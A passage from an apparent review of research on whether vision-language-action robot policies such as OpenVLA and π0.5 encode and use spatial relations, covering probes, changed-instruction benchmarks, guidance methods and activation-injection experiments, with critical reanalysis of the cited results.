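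In an ICML abstract, Buurmeijer and colleagues wrote that action-relevant features were hard to separate linearly in OpenVLA but easy to recover in π0.5. The full paper drops this contrast and reports readable information in both types of architecture, with a larger gap between simulated and real data than between architectures. The comparison was uneven because OpenVLA was the only model tested on its dataset, and it received one image and no measurements of the arm. A model that receives such measurements can simply pass them on. The probes decoded the arm's position and motion, but none decoded the location of an object.

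### Locating a target that the arm misses

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) decoded object positions in *ProbeAct*. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs movements directly as numbers, and tested it on LIBERO-plus, which varies conditions such as lighting, camera and layout. They aimed to detect and correct failed grasps, using the policy's own activations to locate the object.

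The probe had four hidden layers and trained on 50,000 examples. It predicted the coordinates of the task-relevant objects from image-token activations averaged into a four-by-four grid, which roughly preserves where things are in the picture. It did best with activations from layer 8, with an $R^2$ of 0.968, and slightly worse with those from later layers. With the last input token's activations at layer 8 instead, $R^2$ was only 0.815. For this comparison, the researchers matched each predicted position to the best-fitting true position, so the probe didn't have to identify which object was which.

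They then compared the probe's estimate of the target's position with the place where the gripper first closed, across 300 episodes with changed layouts. The average distances from the true position were:

| Episodes | Probe | Gripper |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.9 cm | 23.6 cm |
| Successful | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Failed | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |

The paper's text gives 12.4 cm instead of 10.4 cm for the probe in failed episodes. With either figure, the activations reflected the target's position much more accurately than the arm's movement did. This fits the earlier finding that VLAs often reach for where an object was during training.

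Zhang and colleagues' numbers don't support their further claim that the fault lies only in the part of the policy that generates actions. The probe's error was about three times as large in failed episodes as in successful ones, and a gripper that missed by 10 cm would usually fail to grasp the object. So the activations were probably less accurate too in at least some of the failures. The probe is also powerful enough to compute positions from the image on its own. Training the same probe on the output of the visual encoder, before the language model, would show how much OpenVLA's later layers contribute.

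If the positions of a cup and a plate are both linearly decodable, a probe's success on left-of(cup, plate) adds little evidence that the model encodes the relation itself, because a linear probe can predict it by subtracting one coordinate from the other. A probe can likewise predict "above" in a tower from the objects' heights.

The relation on(bowl, plate) is harder to decode for two reasons. First, it depends on contact, and the probe's average error in successful episodes is larger than the gap between a plate and a bowl held 2 cm above it. Second, it can't be a linear function of position, for the same reason that a probe on raw coordinates fails with three towers in a row. If a linear probe on a VLA's activations could distinguish a bowl on the plate from bowls at the same height on either side of it, for many positions of the plate, that would show the network had computed something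 beyond the coordinates.

### Moving the target independently of the arm

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the most careful of these experiments. It studies MolmoBot in a simulator that lets researchers teleport objects and the arm. To decode positions, they moved the target and the gripper separately, so that the position of one barely predicted the position of the other. They tested linear probes in simulated houses not used to train the probes. This rules out the main shortcut available in LIBERO-Spatial, where a probe can learn what goes with each familiar layout.

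The MolmoBot probes recovered the gripper's position with an $R^2$ of 0.92 and the target's with 0.75, and the error along each axis was smaller than the width of the gripper. Within a single scene, the target's position became readable between layers 12 and 21, from the instruction tokens and the end of the input. The image patches contained little information about it at any layer. In OpenVLA-OFT, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues got their best results from image patches at layer 8. The probing tasks also differed, since the OpenVLA-OFT probe only had to find the relevant objects, while the MolmoBot probe had to give the position of the object named in the instruction.

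Further tests suggest that MolmoBot does not encode every object on the table equally well. A probe trained on the positions of all visible objects failed to follow the target as it moved within a scene, but one trained on the target alone succeeded with images from the fixed camera. Objects that the instruction didn't mention were detectable only patch by patch. This matters for relations because on(bowl, plate) and second-from-left each depend on objects other than the one to pick up. A policy could encode its target's position precisely but the positions of surrounding objects only roughly.

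The researchers also decoded distance, direction and contact between the gripper and the target. Each involves two things, so these properties are closer to spatial relations than anything in the later studies of OpenVLA. Direction had a median error of 11.7°, compared with 33.1° for the baseline. Distance had two separate codes, one for less than 15 cm and one for 15 to 70 cm, with errors of about 1.3 and 3.6 cm. When the researchers erased 32 directions in activation space that carried the long-range code, its $R^2$ fell from 0.84 to almost zero, while that of the short-range code stayed at 0.71. The same two scales appeared in π0.5 and another VLA, MolmoAct2, on recordings of real robots. For distance and direction, however, the researchers moved only the object and kept the arm's starting pose fixed, so they separated these properties less completely from absolute position.

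Of the relations, contact had the most convincing test against proxy cues. The probe reached 91.3% accuracy on ordinary runs, but it could have done well by tracking time, because the gripper touches the target at a predictable stage of the task. The researchers then teleported the object into the gripper too early, or out of it during a grasp. Without further training, the probe still predicted contact well above chance, so it is unlikely that it was only tracking the stage of the task. But contact was already readable from the wrist camera's patches at the first layer, so the signal may depend mostly on how an object looks between the fingers, which would not help the policy recognise contact between a bowl and a plate.

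The stage of the task failed a similar test. A probe on the action expert distinguished reaching, grasping, carrying and placing in ordinary runs. When the researchers froze the arm while it was reaching, the decoded stage shifted towards grasping, and the policy closed the gripper more often. The policy seems to use a lack of arm motion as a cue to grasp. Lu and colleagues' label for the object the robot should move towards next also changes with the stage of the task, so their probes may have relied on a similar cue.

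### Relations in the underlying vision-language models

The vision-language models that VLAs build on might represent relations before any training on robot data. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (Garg and Shani, 2026) and Liao and colleagues both summarize work by Kang and colleagues, who found linear "spatial IDs" in the activations of words in several vision-language models. These IDs indicated where the corresponding objects were, and changing them changed what the model treated as true about the scene. Later layers could get the relation between a cup and a plate by comparing the locations in the activations for "cup" and "plate". A VLA might inherit this mechanism, although fine-tuning on robot data could weaken it.

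Liao and colleagues, whose grey-image test cast doubt on a probe for "above" and "below", give a reason for caution. They ran the same test on two other directions, all from the camera's viewpoint, with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Chance is 50%:

| Direction | Probe accuracy | Answers with the image | Answers with a grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 85% | 82% | 49% |
| Above or below | 94% | 59% | 60% |
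| In front or behind | 77% | 31% | 45% |

The model thus answered questions about above and below, the easiest direction to decode, without using the image. Replacing the image with a real but unrelated one also barely changed these answers. For left and right, the model clearly relied on the image. For depth, it did worse with the image than without it, which suggests that it interpreted a real visual cue backwards. Liao and colleagues found the same three patterns across fourteen models, although the depth reversal emerged only as models grew larger.

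Liao and colleagues blame the 94% on a habit of answering "above", but that can't be the whole explanation. The correct answer was "above" in only 31% of these questions, and a constant habit would not let a probe tell those questions from the rest. The probe must have used something that varied with the correct answer. That could be the names of the objects, since a lamp is usually above a table, or visual information that the model had but didn't use. Running the probe itself on grey images would help distinguish these explanations.

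The reversal of depth may be less of a problem for robots than it seems. The same models used the image correctly for depth at close range and for measured distances, which are closer to what a robot arm needs. Training on demonstrations could also correct a reversed cue, because reaching for the object in front when the instruction says "behind" would increase the training loss. Whether training corrects the cue in practice is an open question.

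Garg and Shani tested how well models represent a relation stated in words. They took descriptions of images and changed a single relation, for instance from "A cup is on a table" to "A cup is beneath a table". A probe trained only on the original descriptions then had to name the new relation out of 16. Their score is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing, so it can be at most 0.938. For CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, the results were:

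- 0.930 from the tokens of the changed word itself
- 0.093 from the average of all tokens
- 0.070 from the single vector that CLIP uses to represent the whole description
- 0.372 from a simple count of the words in the description

The word "beneath" was easy to identify where it occurred, but the summary vector for the whole text lost most of that information. Part of the loss came from compressing several sentences into one vector. When the text contained only the changed sentence, the score for CLIP's summary vector rose to 0.487, about half the word count's score. CLIP also did not encode well which object was which. When Garg and Shani swapped the two objects, as in "cat on mat" and "mat on cat", a probe distinguished the original from the swapped version only 57% of the time.

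These experiments never varied the images, so they don't test whether a model can see that a cup is beneath a table. They also don't imply that a VLA loses the relation in its instruction, because each layer can attend to every token separately, including the word "beneath", instead of relying on one summary vector. The result matters more for probe design, since both Molinari and colleagues and Buurmeijer and colleagues averaged activations over tokens. A relation such as on(bowl, plate) might still be readable from individual tokens even if a probe failed on such an average.

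### What a direct test would require

The grey-image test can be applied to policies with almost no changes. An experimenter could give OpenVLA a blank image and the instruction to take the bowl from the top drawer, then run the probe for inside(bowl, drawer). If the probe still predicts "true", its prediction comes from the instruction. If the prediction changes with the image while the instruction stays the same, the policy has encoded at least some information about the scene.

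None of the VLA experiments above decoded "on", "inside" or an object's place in a row from layouts that varied independently of the relation. For "on", such an experiment could use the same instruction in every scene and place the plate at random. The bowl would rest on the plate in half the scenes and be held 2 cm above it in the other half. The probe would train on some plate positions and be tested on others, and it would have to beat a baseline that receives only the decoded positions of the bowl and the plate.

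To test "inside" and order, the experimenter could reuse the minimal pairs described earlier, in which a bowl and a box swap places or one cup moves to the other end of its row. The simulator in *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* already lets researchers teleport objects this way, so the main additional work would be building the scenes and labeling the relations.

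## Do policies act on the relation named in an instruction?

An experimenter can test whether a policy uses a spatial relation without looking inside the network. For example, the experimenter can place two identical cups on a table, ask the robot for the left one, put everything back, and ask for the right one. Only one word has changed, so a policy that acts on the relation should reach for the other cup. In most published tests of this kind, VLAs usually go to the object or place they learned to reach for in training, though some respond to the changed relation part of the time. Narrow training data probably explains much of the failure.

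### One scene, two instructions

In a scene with $k$ possible tasks, a policy that ignores the instruction can succeed at most $1/k$ of the time, as Hou and Zhao point out in *LangGap* (2026). With two cups, a policy must therefore score above 50% to show that it uses the instruction. As in the stacking tests, the relevant measure is which cup the arm approaches, not whether the grasp succeeds.

Getting both instructions right is not quite enough. If the cups always stood 20 and 40 cm from the left edge of the table during training, the policy could learn a place for each word. Moving both cups 20 cm to the right would reveal this:

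| What the policy learned | Cups at 20 and 40 cm, asked for left / right | Cups at 40 and 60 cm, asked for left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Always reach to 20 cm | Left / left | Neither / neither |
| "Left" means 20 cm, "right" means 40 cm | Left / right | Neither / left |
| The relation | Left / right | Left / right |

Real policies make both kinds of mistake. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* kept each scene fixed but changed the instruction to name a different object. Three VLAs (OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA) still went where the scene's original task would have taken them. π0, π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 did respond to the new instruction, but they went to where the named object had stood during training rather than where it stood in the test scene.

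### Left and right in OpenVLA

*Nouns, Not Modifiers* (2026) tested relations more directly. It tested OpenVLA on six types of instruction in each of 20 simulated scenes, which contained two cans and a third object. Accuracy was 90.0% when the instruction named a specific object, 52.5% when it identified a can by distance, and 47.5% when it used "left" or "right". OpenVLA could evidently reach for objects in these scenes, but its choice between the cans was no more accurate than chance.

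OpenVLA was correct in 80% of scenes for "right" and 15% for "left", a large difference that the average hides. These scores are consistent with a policy that ignores the word and usually goes right. Such a policy, going right with probability $r$, scores $r$ on "right" and at most $1-r$ on "left", so its two accuracies add up to at most 100%, and OpenVLA's add up to 95%. If OpenVLA had understood "right" and guessed on "left", it should have scored about 50% on "left", for a total of about 130%.

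OpenVLA failed in 17 of the 20 scenes when the instruction contained "left". Across the whole study, 93% of failures ended at the wrong can rather than the third object. If that proportion also holds for "left", the arm went to the right-hand can in about 80% of scenes whether the instruction contained "left" or "right".

*Nouns, Not Modifiers* tested one model, released in 2024, on 20 scenes. That is too little evidence for its broad conclusion that policies do not learn compositional spatial reasoning from demonstrations alone.

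### Identical cups on a real table

A newer policy did somewhat better on a real robot. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, placed three identical white cups in a row and fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one. They added a single demonstration each for the left and right cups. They then varied the cups' positions and ran ten trials per instruction:

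| Instruction | Reached for left | Reached for middle | Reached for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Left | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The policy mostly took the middle cup regardless of the instruction. But in all five trials where it was asked for an outer cup and did not take the middle one, it went to the correct side. The chance of that happening with random choices between the two sides is 1 in 32. Unlike OpenVLA's results, these suggest that the relation named in the instruction had some influence on the arm, though five trials are very few.

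In a second scene, identical cans of corn stood on the table, on a plate and in a bowl, and most demonstrations used the can on the table. When asked for the can on the plate, π0.5 reached for it in eight out of ten trials. When asked for the can in the bowl, it reached for that can five times and for the one on the plate five times. It never reached for the can on the table in either case.

Part of the reason may be that "on the plate" names a landmark, which "the cup on the left" does not. The policy could find the plate and take the can nearest to it without representing whether that can is on the plate. An experimenter could test for this by putting one can on the plate and another just beside it.

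Fang and colleagues also tested order in time. They trained π0.5 to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When the instruction reversed the order, the robot often still placed the apple first, and when only the apple was named, the robot frequently added the banana too.

### Household scenes with several candidates

The largest test of changed relations is *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*, which uses 14 manipulation tasks in simulated homes. The instructions identify a target in several ways:

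- direction, such as placing a knife to the right of a cutting board
- a location within furniture, such as the third layer of a cabinet
- distance, such as the box closest to the coffee table
- size, such as the second largest toy
- order, such as the second tool from the left

The policy uses the design of π0.5 with a different vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B. In the baseline, training changes only the action expert, not the vision-language model.

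The benchmark includes 469 held-out episodes, with new arrangements of objects and instructions that reverse the relation used in training. Another 700 episodes keep an arrangement from training but ask for a different target. The table gives the percentage of episodes with each outcome:

| Policy | Held-out: soft / strict success | Changed instruction: soft / strict success | Changed instruction: wrong target |
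|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.6 / 27.9 | 16.1 / 10.0 | 70.0 |
| Vision-language model also fine-tuned | 43.5 / 30.9 | 17.9 / 9.6 | 68.1 |
| Action expert pretrained on other robot data | 40.1 / 24.7 | 16.6 / 8.9 | 66.0 |
| Correct target marked with a dot | 60.3 / 44.8 | 38.0 / 24.9 | 43.9 |

Strict success means the robot completed the task, which for reaching only requires touching the right object. Soft success also counts episodes in which the robot touched none of the candidates but came closest to the right one. If the robot is still holding an object it should put down, soft success counts holding it on the correct side or raising it to the correct shelf.

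Soft success separates choosing a target from handling it, but it also rewards luck. If there are two candidates, an arm that stops short of both gets credit about half the time. Four of the tasks, all about distance, had two candidates per scene. Their results for the baseline work out as follows for the 126 held-out episodes:

| What the robot touched | Episodes | Counted as soft success |
|---|---|---|
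| The right object | 35 | 35 |
| The wrong object | 24 | 0 |
| Neither | 67 | 37 |

The soft success rate on these tasks is 57%, well above the overall average of 41.6%. But guessing would give 50%, so the tasks provide little evidence that the policy used distance.

When the instruction changed in a familiar arrangement, soft success on the same four tasks averaged 24.5%, far below what a policy that didn't understand "closest" would get by guessing. The policy tended to choose the target it had learned for that arrangement.

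Only one of the 14 tasks tests order. The baseline had to choose among 4.6 tools on average, and it achieved soft success in 5 of 32 held-out episodes (15.6%), somewhat less than a random choice would give. With changed instructions, it succeeded in 8% of episodes. Marking the correct tool with a dot raised these rates to 46.9% and 32%. Selecting the right tool was therefore a large part of the problem, but the policy often failed even when the correct tool was marked.

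The same was true across all tasks. The policy didn't need to work out the relation when the dot marked the target, yet with changed instructions the robot still went to a wrong target in 43.9% of episodes. One likely reason is that the dot always matched the familiar target during training, so training did little to make the policy rely on it. The baseline's 16.1% therefore reflects both a failure to interpret relations and a habit strong enough to override an explicit marker.

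### Perception scores and programs that state the relation

A vision-language model that judges relations well might produce a policy that acts on them. In the benchmark's test of this, Qwen3.5-4B answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes and was asked to point to each target. Both sets of scores were compared with soft success across the 14 tasks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. For the baseline, the correlation was 0.71 for questions and 0.66 for pointing. For the policy with dots, it was 0.56 for questions and 0.70 for pointing.

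These correlations are fairly high, but they don't show that the policies use the model's knowledge of relations. The policy with dots receives the correct target from the simulator, so it doesn't need that knowledge, yet its success still correlates with the pointing score. Some tasks are probably easier for both the vision-language model and the arm, for example because they involve fewer or larger objects.

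In a further experiment, the researchers asked Qwen3.5-4B to point to the target and drew the dot there, instead of taking the dot from the simulator. Soft success on held-out episodes was 48.8%, compared with 41.6% for the baseline, which contains the same vision-language model. The model therefore contained some information about the target that the baseline did not use effectively.

The researchers also had language models write programs to control the robot. A program could ask one vision model to point to objects and another to answer questions, convert image points into positions, and move the arm. To find the second tool from the left, it could sort the tools by position. Each language model revised its program over ten practice episodes per task, and the final version then ran on the held-out episodes without further changes:

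| Model that wrote the program | Strict success | Soft success | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 51.4% | 66.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.3% | 61.2% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 33.3% | 50.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.3% | 39.0% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5.1% | 37.1% | 7.2% |

The best programs completed nearly twice as many tasks as the baseline policy without access to the simulator's object positions during the test, so a lack of information in the camera images can't explain all of the baseline's failures. Programs by the two Qwen models ended 83% to 87% of episodes without completing an interaction, so most of their soft success came from partial progress. On the tool task, Qwen3.5-9B's programs had the highest soft success of any model's programs, 62%, but never touched the right tool. The programs were not tested on the changed instructions in familiar scenes.

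### When only the object's name changes

The tendency to repeat a familiar action is not specific to relations. When Jiang and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction, the robot still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated trials. In six real scenes, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and the requested one in 10.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%. A policy that fails on "left" may therefore have trouble with changed instructions in general rather than with relations in particular.

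The probes in that study read tokens that include the new name, so their nearly perfect scores don't show that the policies had connected the name to the object in the image. Attention gives some evidence about that connection. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the request changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but π0.5's attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found mixed results for the same policy. Attention from the words "soup" and "butter" followed those objects when they moved, while attention from "BBQ sauce" showed little preference for the right object. Jiang and colleagues' example may therefore be one of the harder cases. π0.5 seems to locate some named objects correctly and still reach for the wrong place.

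Jiang and colleagues also replaced the nouns in instructions with random ones. In LIBERO-Spatial, for example, "pick up the black bowl next to the ramekin and place it on the ..." could become "pick up the black lamp next to the volcano and place it on the shoe". π0.5 succeeded 98.8% of the time with the original instructions and 99.0% with the random nouns. "Next to the volcano" doesn't tell the policy which bowl to pick up, so a policy can score high on LIBERO-Spatial without using the relation. An unrelated random sentence lowered success to 66.4%, so the policy was still sensitive to the text.

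### Is narrow training data to blame?

In many robot datasets, each scene appears with only one task. Let $O$ be the image, $L$ the instruction and $A$ the demonstrated action. The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the image is known, satisfies

$$I(A;L\mid O) \le H(L\mid O)$$

where $H(L\mid O)$ is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction given the image. If every scene has one instruction, the right-hand side is zero. The demonstrations then provide no reason to use the instruction, and it is unsurprising that policies often succeed without one. *LangForce* (2026) found a related problem in LIBERO-Goal, where the same scene goes with several instructions. A standard VLA was still overconfident when it predicted the instruction's nouns from the image alone.

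Hou and Zhao wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes without moving the objects. π0.5 succeeded in 21.4% of trials on these tasks, compared with 93.8% on the original ones. When the new instruction described the other of two identical bowls, such as the one "to the right of the plate" instead of the one "to the right of the ramekin", π0.5 succeeded in 11 of 100 trials, nine of them on a single task. When the instruction changed only the destination, it failed all 260 trials.

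Training on 56 demonstrations of a single new task raised success on that task from 3.75% to 90%, which Hou and Zhao attribute to memorisation. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised average success on the new ones from 0% to 28%. The new tasks with changed spatial descriptions reached 60%, more than those with changed objects or destinations. But when the training data included all 40 original tasks, average success on the five new ones was 4%.

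Hou and Zhao see this as a fundamental limitation of current VLAs, but their training was light. They adjusted a small set of added weights, using batches of eight examples on one graphics card. A larger training run might avoid this difficulty, and a mix with more than a few new tasks would make success in training depend more on the instruction.

On the real robot, Fang and colleagues found that even two demonstrations made a difference. The table shows completed trials out of ten for π0.5, by number of demonstrations of the requested task:

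| Task | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cup on the plate | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Put the cup in the basket | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Pick up the left cup | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Pick up the right cup | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The policy learned the named destinations faster than it learned left and right. This supports the data explanation, but also suggests that relations between identical objects are harder to learn from the same amount of data.

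In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*, the training data for one task always had the requested book on the same side. The researchers added movement to the start of each demonstration so that the robot began midway between the two books. With changed instructions, the share of episodes ending at the wrong book then fell from 79.7% to 43.5%, and soft success rose from 11.6% to 36.2%. But the robot touched the right book in only 7 of 69 episodes both before and after the change. It more often touched neither book, and 18 of the 32 episodes where this happened counted as soft successes, about as many as expected by chance. The new data weakened the robot's tendency to go to the side used in training but did not clearly teach it the relation.

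### Strengthening the effect of the instruction

Some methods try to make better use of what a policy has already learned. Fang and colleagues' counterfactual action guidance (CAG) computes one action with the instruction, $a_L$, and one without it, $a_0$. It then exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_0 + \omega\,(a_L - a_0)$$

If the arm would move straight ahead without an instruction and 4 cm to the left when asked for the left cup, it moves 6 cm to the left with $\omega = 1.5$. The action without an instruction can come from the same policy or from a second policy trained on images alone.

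On LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that assigns new tasks to familiar LIBERO scenes, π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials on average without CAG. CAG raised this to 40.5%, or to 46.3% with the separately trained image policy. Despite its name, the benchmark's CF-Spatial set tests relations only indirectly, because its tasks mainly target objects that were previously in the background.

The trials with identical cups and cans are a better test of spatial instructions, and the gain from CAG there was small. Across the instructions for left, right, plate and bowl, the robot reached for the correct object in 18 of 40 trials without CAG and 20 of 40 with it. Completed grasps rose from 14 to 20. These counts come from the paper's record of individual trials. Its summary for the two scenes, which also includes the well-trained instructions, reports a larger gain of 16.6 percentage points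 in choosing the target.

Amplifying the effect of the whole instruction can make a robot less likely to reach for the named object when the instruction leads the arm to a remembered place. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* tested π0.5 with CAG after swapping the positions of objects. The robot reached for the alphabet soup in 5 of 50 trials, down from 21 without CAG, and most of its other grasps landed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been.

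The paper's own method, pathway-separated guidance (PSG), treats two effects of the instruction separately. One runs through the image tokens and helps the policy locate the named object, while the other runs directly from the text to the action and favours the remembered place. PSG estimates each effect by blocking its route and measuring how the predicted direction of movement $v$ changes. It then computes

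$$\tilde{v} = v + 5v_g - v_d$$

where $v_g$ is the effect through the image and $v_d$ the direct one. The following percentages are for trials in which the gripper first closed on the requested target, or first touched it in tasks without a grasp:

| Policy | Objects moved | Instruction changed | LIBERO-CF (three sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 62.6 | 44.6 | 17.7 |
| π0.5 with CAG | 61.1 | 47.7 | 24.7 |
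| π0.5 with PSG | 76.5 | 50.4 | 30.9 |
| RSS, which requires training | 78.7 | 58.8 | Not tested |

PSG helped more when objects moved than when the instruction changed. It did not help with the BBQ sauce, where the policy had not connected the name to the object. PSG might also fail to help with "left" if the policy has not connected that word to a particular cup.

Broader training may be a better remedy than guidance. In April 2026 the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.7, a successor to π0.5. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a steerable generalist model. The experiments above did not include it, so they can't show whether newer, more broadly trained policies still reach for the middle cup when asked for the left one.

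## What happens when the internal representation is changed?

To show that a policy uses its internal representation of a relation, an experimenter has to change that representation while keeping the image and the instruction the same. Probes and behavioural tests cannot show this. Researchers have used such interventions to change a robot's speed, its grasp, the object it reaches for and the place it reaches to, but none of the experiments described here changed a relation between two objects.

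### Three ways to intervene

Activation patching needs two runs. Suppose the instruction in run A asks for the left cup, and in run B, with the same scene, for the right one. The experimenter repeats run B but replaces its activations at layer $\ell$ with those recorded in run A. If $M$ measures the outcome, such as how far the arm moves to the left, the effect of the patch is

$$E(\ell) = M\big(B \text{ with } a_\ell^B \leftarrow a_\ell^A\big) - M(B)$$

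If the arm moves 10 cm left in run A, 10 cm right in run B and 6 cm left when run B is patched with activations from run A, the patch has shifted the movement by 16 cm, or 80% of the difference between the two runs. But a patch copies everything at that location, including which cup the instruction named, where it stands and any movement the policy has already planned. It can isolate a relation only if the runs form a minimal pair and the patch is applied before the policy has turned the relation into a movement.

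Another method removes the direction that a probe reads. If the probe's weights are $w$ and the activations are $h$, the experimenter replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

The score $w \cdot h'$ is then zero for every input, so the probe can no longer distinguish true from false. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) removed directions that predicted π0.5's next action with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.98, and the robot failed its tasks. That suggests the policy needs those directions, but removing other directions might also have made it fail.

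Steering adds a chosen vector $v$ to the activations, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The steering vector can come from a probe or from the average difference between activations in two conditions. The effect of steering is easier to distinguish from damage than the effect of removal, because steering should produce a particular new behaviour.

All three methods need controls. One control is a random change of the same size, which shows how much any disturbance of that size affects the robot. When Grant and colleagues replaced the activations in π0.5's last two layers with random ones of the same size, success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 95% to 30%. Another control is a patch from a different attempt at the same task, which shows whether copying activations does harm by itself. In π0.5, such patches lowered success by 0.1 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the set of tasks.

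### Playing one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues studied five VLAs and ACT, a smaller policy that takes no instruction, in more than 420,000 rollouts (attempts at a task). In their main experiment, they recorded a policy's activations while it completed task A. They then gave it the scene and instruction of task B and overwrote its activations at every time step with those from task A. In π0.5, they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, which are the last two of its 18 layers (numbered from 0).

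To decide which task the arm was following, they compared its action $a_t$ with the actions from ordinary runs of both tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B)$$

The cosine is 1 when two actions point in the same direction. A positive $\Delta_t$ means the arm's action is closer to task A, whose activations the researchers injected. Their main override rate leaves out ties, where $\Delta_t$ is within 0.05 of zero, but they also report a rate over all steps.

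| Policy | Override rate without ties | Override rate over all steps | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

How ties are treated makes no difference for π0.5 but a large difference for X-VLA, where 60.0% of steps were ties. The rates over all steps for X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 also use a different measure, gripper velocity. With the original measure, X-VLA's rate over all steps is 39.5%. ACT's actions did not change under injection, so it provides no evidence either way.

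Injecting random activations into π0.5 gave an override rate of 45.5% over 200 episodes, close to the 50% expected by chance. The model's 99.6% override rate therefore can't come from a general tendency to fall back on a familiar movement when disturbed. But the overall rates for SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 are not far above chance, and each combines very different results. In SmolVLA, the rate was 78.6% for injections into the action expert and 25.6% for injections into the vision-language part. In GR00T N1.5, it ranged from 33.3% on long tasks to 85.6% on LIBERO-Goal.

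Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm, using two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking two blocks. When they injected activations from the stacking task, the robot stacked the blocks in all 26 trials in which the instruction mentioned the toy. In the opposite direction, it carried out the injected task in 18 of 26 trials and began the other eight by reaching for the injected task's target. Without an injection it never did the other task, and with random activations it did so once in 48 trials.

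The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded coordinates, where it often closed on empty air. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them in the wrong order. They conclude that the policy uses the scene to select a "coordinate-bound motor program" but not to guide the program as it runs.

### Why the arm follows the old path

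This conclusion goes further than the experiment allows, because the researchers injected the activations so close to the output. If π0.5 turns random noise $\epsilon$ into an action in $K$ steps, and $v_k$ is the predicted direction at step $k$, the recorded action in task A was

$$a^A = \epsilon_A + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k^A$$

Overwriting the last layer fixes every $v_k$ at its recorded value, whatever the cameras show. The new action is therefore

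$$a = a^A + (\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A)$$

If the noise is also the same, the policy outputs exactly the recorded action. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation, and on the real arm they reused the recorded noise. The arm was therefore playing back a recording and could not have followed an object to a new place. It would have done the same even if the policy had originally computed every movement from a correct representation of the scene's spatial relations. In the simulated experiments the noise differed, which added a random error to each action, but the actions still did not depend on scene B.

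A variant with partial injections has the same weakness. The researchers blended the recorded activations, weighted by $\alpha$, with the live ones, weighted by $1-\alpha$. The arm followed the recorded task in 4 of 35 episodes at $\alpha = 0.25$ and in 34 of 35 at $\alpha = 0.5$. But they blended at layer 16 and again at layer 17, so the live signal's weight fell to roughly $(1-\alpha)^2$, or only a quarter at $\alpha = 0.5$. Averaging two planned movements with these weights would probably give a similar result.

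Without an injection, the robot reached the displaced object, and this run is a better guide to how the policy normally works. It shows that π0.5 could use the camera image to adjust to a shift of 10 to 15 cm, at least on this arm. However, other results without injection show strong dependence on layout, which supports the idea that the policy is tied to familiar positions in some tasks. In one long simulated task, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting layouts in one group but succeeded from 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring groups.

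The injection shows that by layer 16 the action expert represents a movement to make, rather than an object it still has to locate. It leaves open whether earlier layers used a relation, such as a bowl being next to a ramekin, to choose that movement.

Grant and colleagues injected activations earlier in OpenVLA-OFT, at layers 0, 8, 16, 24 and 31 separately and at all layers together. Excluding ties, the override rate on LIBERO-Spatial was 90.8%, and the policy completed the visible task in only 0.4% of episodes. On LIBERO-Goal, it was 100%, so even injections at the earliest layer redirected the policy whenever there was no tie. But these experiments could also replace the activations for the image and the instruction. At layer 0, that is almost the same as giving the policy the other scene and instruction, so the arm would follow task A whether the policy used relations, coordinates or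 neither.

### Taking the instruction away and putting it back

Grant and colleagues also argue that policies use the instruction only when the scene leaves the task unclear. On LIBERO-Spatial, where each scene has two identical bowls, an empty instruction reduced success from 91.0% to 55.0% for π0.5, from 92.0% to 58.0% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 98.0% to 48.0% for X-VLA. These rates are close to the 50% that a policy would score if it picked a bowl at random and made no other mistakes. The instruction therefore seems to help mainly with choosing the bowl. But the policy need not understand the spatial relation in the instruction, since π0.5 did just as well when the nouns were random.

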